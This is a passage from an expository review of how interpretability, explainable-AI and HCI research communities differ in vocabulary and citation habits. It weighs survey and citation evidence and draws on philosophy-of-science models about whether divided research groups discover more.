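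Even a perfect citation network would not show which papers researchers know or use. Researchers sometimes leave out a paper they know, or one they have little need of, as Hewitt and Liang did with the sanity checks for saliency maps. They may also cite a paper without using its results. Miller's survey of the social sciences is among the ten computer science works cited most by computer scientists in Jacovi's collection, yet few XAI papers test explanations on people.

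### How to isolate vocabulary

Researchers need to measure how much communities' vocabularies differ before they can test whether words keep those communities apart. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) proposed a measure now known as *jargon distance*. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a writer from one field and a reader from another, each with a codebook that gives short codes to words common in their own field. The more the fields' vocabularies differ, the longer the writer's message becomes when it has to use the reader's codebook.

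Suppose that HCI researchers use only three words for their subject: "intelligibility" half the time, and "explanation" and "interpretability" a quarter of the time each. Machine-learning researchers use "interpretability" half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The best code for a word that appears half the time is 1 bit long, and for a word that appears a quarter of the time, 2 bits. An HCI writer's average word then takes

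own codebook: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

reader's codebook: ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits

Communication efficiency is 1.5 / 1.75, or about 86%, and the jargon distance is the remaining 14%. Vilhena and colleagues applied the measure to phrases in papers from the JSTOR archive. Efficiency generally fell with distance between fields in the citation network, but at different rates. Jargon divided the ecological sciences sharply, while the social sciences were relatively integrated.

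Jargon distance only compares how often fields use each word, so it would miss the difference between what a lawyer and an engineer mean by "explanation". In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) developed a method that also detects common words with special meanings in particular fields. They found that papers with more jargon nearly always had less influence outside their own discipline. This does not prove that the jargon limited their influence, since highly specialised work tends to have more jargon and fewer interested outsiders.

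The main difficulty is that specialties with similar vocabulary also tend to cite each other more. Dias, Gerlach and colleagues (2017), in *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines*, compared 225 specialties and found a rank correlation of 0.76 between how different their language was and how little they cited each other. Specialties that share a subject share words and references, so this correlation would exist even if vocabulary had no effect on what people read.

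A study of interpretability could compare pairs of papers that use the same method for the same purpose, and record whether the later paper cites the earlier one. The researchers would have to sort the papers by what they do instead of what they call it. Pugh and colleagues had a language model sort 22,936 articles by reading their abstracts, and human readers confirmed 93% to 100% of its labels for the three main subfields.

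Suppose researchers find 200 pairs of papers whose authors publish at the same conferences and have similar funders. Half of the pairs share their main terms, and in 30 of those 100, one paper cites the other. The same is true of 18 of the 100 pairs with different terms. This difference of 12 percentage points would suggest that vocabulary affects citation. If the difference were close to zero, and citations were rare only between papers from different conferences, the venues would be a more likely cause of the missing citations.

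There may be too few suitable pairs, in which case researchers could study groups that changed their terms. Epidemiologists mostly wrote "individual-based model", as ecologists do, until around 2010, when they switched to "agent-based model". A study could check whether epidemiologists cited ecologists less afterwards. In interpretability, many NLP researchers had begun to call their work mechanistic by 2024, and a study could check whether mechanistic researchers then cited them more. But some of these NLP researchers also started attending mechanistic workshops around then, so the new label would not be the only possible cause of an increase. Sharing a term is clearly not enough by itself, since cancer researchers and epidemiologists both prefer "agent-based model" but still mostly cite their own subfield.

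The study would also have to test whether anyone missed a useful result. Gehrmann (2025) did this for two other fields in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. *Reward models* score a language model's answers during training, and *evaluation metrics* score its answers after training. The two do nearly the same job, but their researchers use different terms. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year from each field and found that fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. He identified the fields of the cited papers by words such as "metric" and "reward", so a paper that used unusual terms could be assigned to neither.

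Gehrmann then tested a small, three-year-old translation metric on a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark's creators had concluded that difficult translations needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any translation metrics. On translations from English into Chinese, the metric agreed with human judges 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model. It came within a point of the best model on translations into German but did much worse on translations into English. The benchmark's creators had therefore missed a useful result, but only for some languages. AxBench similarly compared sparse autoencoders with older interpretability methods, though it did not examine who had cited whom.

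As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a citation analysis comparing mechanistic interpretability with explainable AI. The closest work is probably a 2024 citation graph by Marius Mosbach and colleagues, which covers the influence of interpretability research on the rest of NLP. A dataset that Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled for *Mechanist*, an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments, may be suitable for the comparison. It contains about 13,000 papers and blog posts, with citation links for the papers. The team labelled each one by what it studies, which methods it uses and what it is for, and merged labels that meant the same thing, because keyword searches kept missing related work. The blog posts come mainly from Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, so anyone using the dataset to compare the two fields would still have to add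 forum posts.

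## What surveys, interviews and counts of papers show

Some researchers have questioned their colleagues directly about which work they use and what they think is missing, or counted what papers contain.

### How NLP papers cite interpretability research

Critics complained that interpretability research rarely helps anyone build better language models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues checked this in *From Insights to Actions* (2024), using a citation graph and a survey. They studied "interpretability and analysis" (IA), a track at ACL and EMNLP, the two largest NLP conferences. They defined IA broadly as work that aims to understand more deeply how NLP systems behave or work internally. This includes studies of robustness as well as probes and circuits.

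They started with 9,248 papers from the two conferences between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers. A classifier predicted the track of papers from outside the two conferences, but in a hand-checked sample it missed more than half of the IA papers. They therefore repeated their main test using only conference papers with known tracks.

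In this smaller set, IA papers received 2,283 citations, 63% of them from other tracks, so NLP interpretability was not cut off from the rest of NLP. The other 37% came from IA papers, which made up only about 7% of the papers counted by track, so IA papers cited each other about five times as often as chance would predict. Other tracks also favoured their own work, and IA was about average in how much it did so.

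The team also used two less familiar measures. The *citation success index*, which Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, proposed for comparing journals, is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another:

index = (pairs won + half of the pairs tied) / all pairs

Suppose three IA papers have 2, 5 and 9 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 5 and 40. Of the nine possible pairs, the IA paper has more citations in four and ties in one, so the index is 4.5 / 9 = 50%. The translation papers average almost three times as many citations, but only because of the paper with 40, which has little effect on the index. In the actual 2023 data, IA papers scored 57.1% against machine translation papers. That is a modest lead, since a journal with twice another's average citation rate typically scores about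 70% against it. Only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better than IA that year.

The second measure, *betweenness centrality*, shows how often a paper lies on the shortest route through the citation graph between two other papers:

betweenness of k = sum over pairs of [shortest routes through k / all shortest routes]

When a shortest route between a translation paper and a dialogue paper runs through paper k, that pair adds 1 to k's total if the route is the only shortest one, or ½ if a second route of the same length avoids k. Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives a score from 0 to 1. The median IA paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language model track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The scores are small because the graph has so many pairs.

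Leydesdorff (2009), in *"Betweenness Centrality" as an Indicator of the "Interdisciplinarity" of Scientific Journals*, warned that large journals can have high betweenness just because they have many links. Mosbach's team checked for a similar problem and found a correlation of only 0.328 between a paper's betweenness and its citations, compared with Leydesdorff's 0.509 for journals. Even so, a citation path through a paper does not show that its ideas influenced later work. Other papers mostly cited the influential IA papers as background, and 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside IA showed no strong influence from any IA paper.

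These results are evidence against the idea that interpretability researchers in NLP were isolated from their colleagues. The study did not compare NLP interpretability, explainable AI and HCI, so it offers little evidence about the divisions between them. Its starting set also left out BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences, and the forums and blogs where mechanistic interpretability researchers published.

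### What NLP researchers said

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on IA. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without IA findings, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on IA or read a lot of it rated its effect lower than others did, perhaps because they were judging the average paper while outsiders knew only the best ones. Nobody has seen how NLP would have developed without this research, and the researchers deliberately left "progress" undefined.

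The last main question, which was optional, asked what was missing from IA research and how it should change. The team coded only 42 answers, and a quarter of them (ten or eleven) mentioned the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding. These respondents wanted general findings about models instead of scattered observations, which is different from wanting common terms. About 10% of the answers mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods, which is closer to the problem of incompatible tests.

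The survey began by giving all respondents the same definition of the field, with probing, attribution and mechanistic interpretability as examples. This was sensible, since respondents needed to know what they were rating, but it made the survey poorly suited to detecting confusion over terminology.

Respondents also reported how often they used concepts from IA research, and the typical respondent outside IA answered "sometimes". The examples in the question included both "probing", an NLP term, and "residual stream", the mechanistic community's name for the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, so the answers don't show whether people used one community's vocabulary or both. The 29 papers that more than one respondent named as an influence are a better clue. About seven concerned probing and five mechanistic interpretability, so the group as a whole was reading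 work under both labels.

The team recruited through its own networks, social media and mailing lists. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only one was a practitioner who did not do research. Researchers who ignored IA entirely probably had little interest in a survey about it.

### What 617 papers contain

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, that explainability researchers develop too many methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. As evidence, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The team includes Cynthia Rudin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who worked on the apartment-price experiments.

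According to Gemini, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. While 56% claimed a test of faithfulness, only 11% claimed a study with users. The team wanted to know what papers claimed, not whether the claims were sound.

The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%. That is accurate enough to support the figure of 77%, but it casts doubt on the figures of 11%. If no paper had contained a formal definition and Gemini had wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, the result would have been almost the same. The 25 checks were spread over 20 questions, too few to show how often Gemini was wrong about definitions. The figures were similar across conferences, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same model would probably make the same mistakes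 everywhere.

The question was about a "formal mathematical definition", so a paper that carefully explained its terms in ordinary language should have counted as a "no". The 11% therefore does not mean that 89% of papers left their terms undefined.

Terminology affected which papers the team counted. The team searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns, then had Gemini keep papers that described their main subject as explaining models. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, admits that a paper counts as part of the field simply by describing itself that way, and calls this another problem with the terminology.

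The position paper uses "XAI" for post-hoc methods and, like Rudin's earlier work, separates them from models that people can read directly. Yet Gemini classified about 50% of papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only 25% as mainly about post-hoc explanations. Either the keyword search returned many papers that the team was not criticising, or Gemini applied "interpretable by construction" more loosely than the team did. Either way, the percentages may not describe post-hoc research accurately.

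The count suggests that researchers get more papers accepted by proposing methods than by defining goals, although it does not include rejected papers. It cannot show whether missing definitions slowed anyone down. Testing that would require comparing similar papers with and without definitions to see whether later researchers found those with definitions easier to build on.

### How users chose and checked their methods

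Srinivas recalls that the organisers of a 2023 workshop on applications of explainable AI received surprisingly few papers about real uses. They wondered whether the successful applications were hidden inside companies or other academic fields, and the position paper's survey was partly an attempt to find out. It had 43 respondents, but the team left nine out of its main analysis because they had used only directly interpretable models and the questions about post-hoc methods did not apply to them. Only six of the remaining 34 worked in industry, so the survey was weak evidence about what companies were doing.

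The 34 respondents named 40 different methods. Feature attribution was the most popular type, and the 24 people who used it named 16 methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the wide choice of methods on a lack of clear definitions, but accept that different tasks may need different methods. Some of the variety may be superficial, because Tessa Han's work showed that eight popular attribution methods are versions of the same approximation.

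Convenience mattered more than evidence when people chose a method. Of the 34 respondents, 53% said their method was easy to implement or well documented and 47% said it was popular, while 29% mentioned rigorous research and testing. They could select several reasons, as they could when asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| How respondents checked correctness | Share of 34 |
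|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 38% |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 35% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 15% |
| Ran a user study | 12% |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 9% |

The most common check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The term "sanity checks" is also ambiguous. Adebayo and colleagues used it for their tests with randomised models, but a survey respondent might have meant only checking that a higher debt ratio counted against a loan applicant, as expected.

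Respondents also understood "correctness" in different ways. Among the nine who used only interpretable models, some pointed out that their model was already interpretable, while others seem to have answered as if asked whether the explanations were useful to experts.

Of the 34 people asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% did not know which method to choose. Clearer definitions might reduce these problems, but the listed difficulties did not include unclear terminology, so nobody could select it as a cause. Most people still found the methods useful, with 26 of the 34 saying they had helped moderately or significantly. The team warns that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand, as Kaur's experiments showed.

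### Could better foundations emerge from practice?

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. One is that the field is too young for foundations, because many existing methods are broken and researchers would do better to discard them than to build theories around them. The team replies that it wants clear goals and rigorous tests for future methods more than theorems about existing ones.

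Another objection is that quick, practical work helps users now, whereas foundational work may take years. The team considers this shortsighted because clear principles could lead to larger, more lasting advances and keep researchers from pursuing dead ends.

The third objection is that a field's foundations often come last. Engineers built successful deep-learning systems long before anyone could explain why they worked, so explainability researchers might also reach agreement through trial and error. The team replies that deep-learning researchers could see their predictions improving on shared benchmarks. Explainability researchers have no equally clear sign of progress, so more methods will probably add to the confusion.

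This last reply is convincing for explainability as a whole, but less so for narrower questions. The results of AxBench and Google DeepMind's tests on sparse autoencoders were clear enough for the DeepMind team to change its priorities. These tests needed a specific task and a good baseline, but not an agreed definition of "explanation". The team could fairly say that such tests are the foundations it has in mind. It does not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and it mostly exempts research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

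Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that gave computer vision researchers a common measure of progress. The position paper does not recommend a single benchmark for studies with people, because users and their tasks differ too much.

### Fifteen interviews about two words

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* provides the most direct evidence about terminology. The interviewers asked 15 participants to define "explainability" and "interpretability" in NLP and to say how they differ. Seven treated the terms as synonyms, but ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its internals, and ten associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, regardless of what happens inside the model.

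Given these numbers, at least two people must have called the words interchangeable and also given "interpretability" the more technical meaning. They may have seen a difference but ignored it in everyday use, or they may have looked for one only because they were asked. Participants received the questions in advance, so some could also have looked up the definitions.

The interviewers found that people in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than academics. They give no figures, and they interviewed only five or six academics, depending on whether a data scientist at a research laboratory counts as one. The pattern is plausible because a company team can settle on one usage, while academics read papers that use several.

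Most participants wanted common definitions, which they thought would especially help newcomers. But the interviewers recruited only people they considered experts, usually with at least two years' experience, so they did not interview newcomers, the group most likely to be confused. They approached 94 experts, found mainly through existing contacts, referrals and online searches, and few agreed to take part.

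The interviewers list ten obstacles to using explanations in practice, and ambiguous terminology is part of one of them. Other obstacles include the amount of computation required, poorly maintained software and the difficulty of evaluating explanations. Of the 15 participants, 11 were dissatisfied with their methods, but the interviewers do not attribute this to terminology. All 15 had used LIME, SHAP or similar methods, so they had chosen the same kind of tool despite disagreeing about the words "explainability" and "interpretability".

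### Reported confusion and actual costs

Many authors say that inconsistent terms do harm. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems, says that unclear definitions can hinder progress and that ideally they would be settled "once and for all", though it acknowledges that other researchers consider this futile. Zhong writes that varying meanings make explanation methods harder to compare and evaluate. Both claims are reasonable, but a researcher can find inconsistent terms annoying without losing any work because of them.

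*Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a literature review, reports that the reviewers could not be sure their keyword search was complete, because researchers used different terms for the same idea and the same terms for different ideas. The reviewers could not say how many papers they had missed or whether those papers would have changed their conclusions.

Reviewers can miss fewer papers by searching for several terms. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Meike Nauta and colleagues treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as equivalent so that they would not exclude work over its wording. A broader search finds papers that use synonyms, but reviewers then have to remove papers that use the same word for something else, as Abdul's team did.

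In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) collected 14,676 papers through a range of searches and used a language model to select those that applied or discussed interpretability methods for text. The model judged 2,009 relevant. In a hand-checked sample of 100 papers, 96% of those it had judged relevant were. The model also sorted the papers by method, so Calderon and Reichart could compare fields without relying entirely on each field's own labels.

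The share of papers that explained how a model's internal parts work was five times as high in NLP as in other fields. In healthcare, 67% of papers explained individual decisions, which matter to patients and doctors. In neuroscience, 75% looked for general patterns, and most papers used probes, a method evidently taken from NLP, to compare language models with brain activity.

Calderon and Reichart attribute the differences to what people in each field need and which software is easy to use. This is partly a guess, because they did not ask the papers' authors. But it fits the answers in Moshkovitz's survey, where ease of implementation was the most common reason for choosing a method. A hospital researcher who picks SHAP because it has a convenient software package would probably pick it even if everyone agreed on what "explainability" meant.

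## When separate research groups find more

Some philosophers and sociologists of science argue that a divided field can discover more than a united one. Their arguments concern what researchers work on, how much they hear from each other and whether they need common terms to cooperate.

### Working on the less promising method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist chooses it. If it fails, nobody finds the structure. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have had a better chance of finding the structure if some of them had built models.

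Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right.

In one version of Kitcher's model, each extra person raises a method's chance of success by less than the last one did:

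chance of success with n people = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is a method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the chance rises toward p as more people work on it. Suppose there are ten chemists, p is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model building, and k is 0.3 for both. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can be added. If all ten chemists use crystallography, the group's chance is 47.5%. If six use crystallography and four build models, it is 41.7% + 21.0% = 62.7%, the highest chance any split gives.

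Selfish chemists can come close to this split. Suppose finding the structure earns a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten use crystallography, each has a 4.75% chance of winning. A chemist who switched to building models alone would have a 7.8% chance, so she switches. Others follow until seven use crystallography and three build models. Then nobody gains by switching, and the group's chance of finding the structure is 61.7%.

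This mechanism depends on contact between researchers. The chemist switches because she knows that nobody else is building models. Kitcher thought it could be enough for researchers to have a rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Researchers who don't read another community's work may lack even that, so both communities may crowd into the same method.

Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them, so a researcher who switches alone gains nothing. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by switching and bringing the graduate students along. Mechanistic interpretability has its own funders and recruits, so it could also provide enough people if its researchers chose a method that others were neglecting.

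Kitcher's chemists also know each method's prospects in advance. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised his model, and Weisberg's project page, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative in which scientists learn how good an approach is only by exploring. Kitcher also assumes that the chemists all want the same thing and can recognise a correct answer. These two assumptions matter more for explainability research, because the four specialists who examined the refused loan wanted different things, and researchers still have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful.

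### Why hearing every result can mislead a group

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied researchers who have to learn which method is better. In his first example, four medical researchers have an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she prefers, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% probability if the new treatment is better and a 60% probability if it is worse.

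A researcher who hears one such result multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic of the four starts with odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 56%, so she would test the new treatment again. When she also hears her colleague's result, the odds fall to 0.86, a probability of 46%, and she stops testing it. The other three now also put the probability below 50%. They learn nothing about the new treatment from working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that both tests give misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

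Zollman then simulated larger groups thousands of times, with an old method that worked 50% of the time and a new one that worked 50.1%. In a *complete* network, everyone sees everyone else's results. In a *cycle*, the researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results. Cycles settled on the better method more often than complete networks of the same size, but took longer. Zollman found the same trade-off when he compared the possible networks of three to six researchers. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed their method in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. With fewer links, a run of bad luck misleads only a few people, and somebody is likely to keep testing the better method.

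Zollman recommended fewer links only if the network stays connected, so that good results eventually reach everyone. If two communities never exchange results, one may find the better method while the other uses the worse one indefinitely.

### How often the effect occurs

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network was right in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

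Fewer links therefore help only when learning is hard because the group is small, the experiments are small or the methods are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd that researchers should share less when good data are scarce. They prefer remedies that don't require anyone to ignore data, such as having stubborn researchers who keep testing both methods, or requiring more data before anyone drops one. *Better than Best*, another simulation study, found that a group can do better if its members copy a randomly chosen solution that improves on their own than if they always copy the best one they know.

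Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the effect is less likely to matter in real communities than earlier work suggested, though they mention two experiments with people that found some evidence of a similar effect.

Interpretability researchers may meet some of Zollman's conditions. Many of their experiments are small, and the results can be hard to interpret. But some methods have differed greatly in performance, such as sparse autoencoders and simpler methods in AxBench. In Zollman's model, when the difference is that large, less contact only delays the discovery of the better method. Zollman also assumes that everyone can use a neighbour's results. Two teams that corrupt their prompts differently and report different kinds of scores cannot easily pool their results, even if they talk often.

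Real researchers also sometimes return to a method they had abandoned, unlike those in Zollman's model. Many mechanistic researchers had set gradient methods aside, but returned to them with attribution patching.

### Cooperating without agreeing on words

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes the work of a natural history museum in Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment shapes evolution. He relied on amateur collectors who liked camping and wanted to preserve California's wildlife, on trappers who wanted money, and on a university that wanted to serve the state. They cooperated for decades without agreeing on what the work was for.

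Star and Griesemer explain this partly through *boundary objects*, things that several groups share and each group uses in its own way. Groups define a boundary object loosely when they use it together and more precisely when they use it separately. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. Other examples were the museum's collection, which people could use without discussing their purposes, and the concept of a species, which was vague enough for amateurs and professionals to share.

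People can use the same counterfactual explanation without agreeing on what an explanation is. A loan applicant can treat "the bank would have accepted you with a debt ratio of 30%" as advice, her lawyer as grounds for a challenge, and a computer scientist as the solution to a search problem. "Faithfulness" similarly has a loose common meaning, but each community tests it differently.

Besides loose concepts, the museum relied on strict, simple instructions that Grinnell gave collectors for preserving an animal and recording where and when they caught it. The instructions covered how to do the work but not why, so an amateur could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, and a biologist could use the specimen years later. Explainability researchers have many loose terms but few procedures like these, even for activation patching.

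In *Trading Zone*, the historian Peter Galison makes a similar argument about physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate journals and conferences, and may use words such as "mass" and "energy" in significantly different ways. Galison compares them to peoples who trade with each other. Two groups can agree on the terms of an exchange even if the goods mean entirely different things to them. Trading groups often develop a limited common language, which may begin as a few specialised words and can grow into a full language.

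Galison argues that this disunity makes physics stronger. When theorists abandon a theory, experimenters and instrument builders can carry on with methods that still work, so the whole subject does not collapse at once. The benefit also depends on trade between the groups, since physicists can't use an instrument they never hear about.

People also seem to build a common language as they work together, so they don't need to finish it before they start. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* applies Galison's idea to the Radiation Laboratory, the American radar project of the Second World War, and argues that such projects practically require participants to create an "interlanguage". One smaller example in interpretability is the MIB benchmark. The NLP and mechanistic researchers who built it had to agree on tasks and scores, but not on what "mechanistic" means.

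### Outsiders and surprising combinations

There is also statistical evidence that outsiders contribute something. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described each paper's content by its keywords and its context by the journals it cites. They trained a model on earlier years to predict which combinations would appear next, and counted a paper as surprising if its combination was unlikely.

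The model represents each keyword by how strongly it belongs to various fields. Suppose there are only two fields, and "insulin" belongs to them in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, "diabetes" 0.8 and 0.2, and "laser" 0.1 and 0.9. To see how well two keywords fit together, one multiplies their proportions for each field and adds the results:

insulin and diabetes: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

insulin and laser: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

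The model also accounts for each keyword's popularity. If all three are equally popular, a paper on insulin and lasers is the more surprising one.

Shi and Evans defined a hit as a paper among the 10% most cited from its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and papers with the most surprising mix of cited journals about four times as likely. Papers that were most surprising in both ways were about five times as likely.

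They also measured the distance between the journal that published a paper and the journals where its authors usually published. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Distance predicted hits better than the variety of backgrounds in a team or in one person's career. The pattern was even stronger in physics, but it did not hold for patents.

These are correlations, and citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is right. Shi and Evans also had only published papers, so they could not count the outsiders whose work reviewers rejected, which may be a serious omission. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece, discusses a study that found a bias against researchers who leave their established field. Earlier research on interdisciplinary work gave mixed results. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity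 Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* cites a study of Dutch physicists in which groups that published more outside physics received fewer citations, although the difference was smaller after adjustment.

Even taken at face value, Shi and Evans's result favours researchers who take their work into another field over those who stay in their own. The successful outsiders in their study published in the distant field's journals. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers were outsiders to machine learning, but until mid-2023 they mostly wrote for their own forums. Separation still plays a part, because researchers can only be outsiders if the fields are distinct.

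Differing terminology would make it hard to repeat this study with interpretability papers. In biomedicine, curators assign keywords from a standard list, so a new name for an old method should not make a paper look surprising. Without such a list, a paper on "steering vectors" might look more surprising than one on "diagnostic classifiers" even if the two did nearly the same thing.

### Different methods or the same method

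Kitcher and Zollman both describe groups that gain by trying different methods for the same purpose. The best example in this field is the split between circuits and saliency maps in computer vision, two lines of research that used different methods to explain an image classifier's output. Disappointing saliency maps had put Chris Olah's senior colleague off interpretability altogether, much as two unlucky tests put Zollman's researchers off a good treatment. A separate group with its own name could keep working on circuits despite that disappointment.

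The split between NLP and mechanistic researchers fits this pattern less well, because both groups looked for directions in a language model's activations and intervened on them. This is like assigning more chemists to crystallography in Kitcher's example. Adding four chemists to the six already working on crystallography raises its chance of success by less than six percentage points, whereas the same four add 21 points by building models. The gain may be even smaller if the newcomers unknowingly repeat experiments that the others have already done.

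In Zollman's model, repeating an experiment helps because it provides more data, but only to someone who sees both results. The 2023 steering experiments therefore strengthen the 2018 NLP work only for readers who know about both.

HCI researchers use different methods from the rest of the field, but mostly to answer different questions. A user study does not test what a network computes, so it cannot succeed where activation patching has failed. The two groups may still gain from specialising, but neither Kitcher's model nor Zollman's describes that kind of gain.
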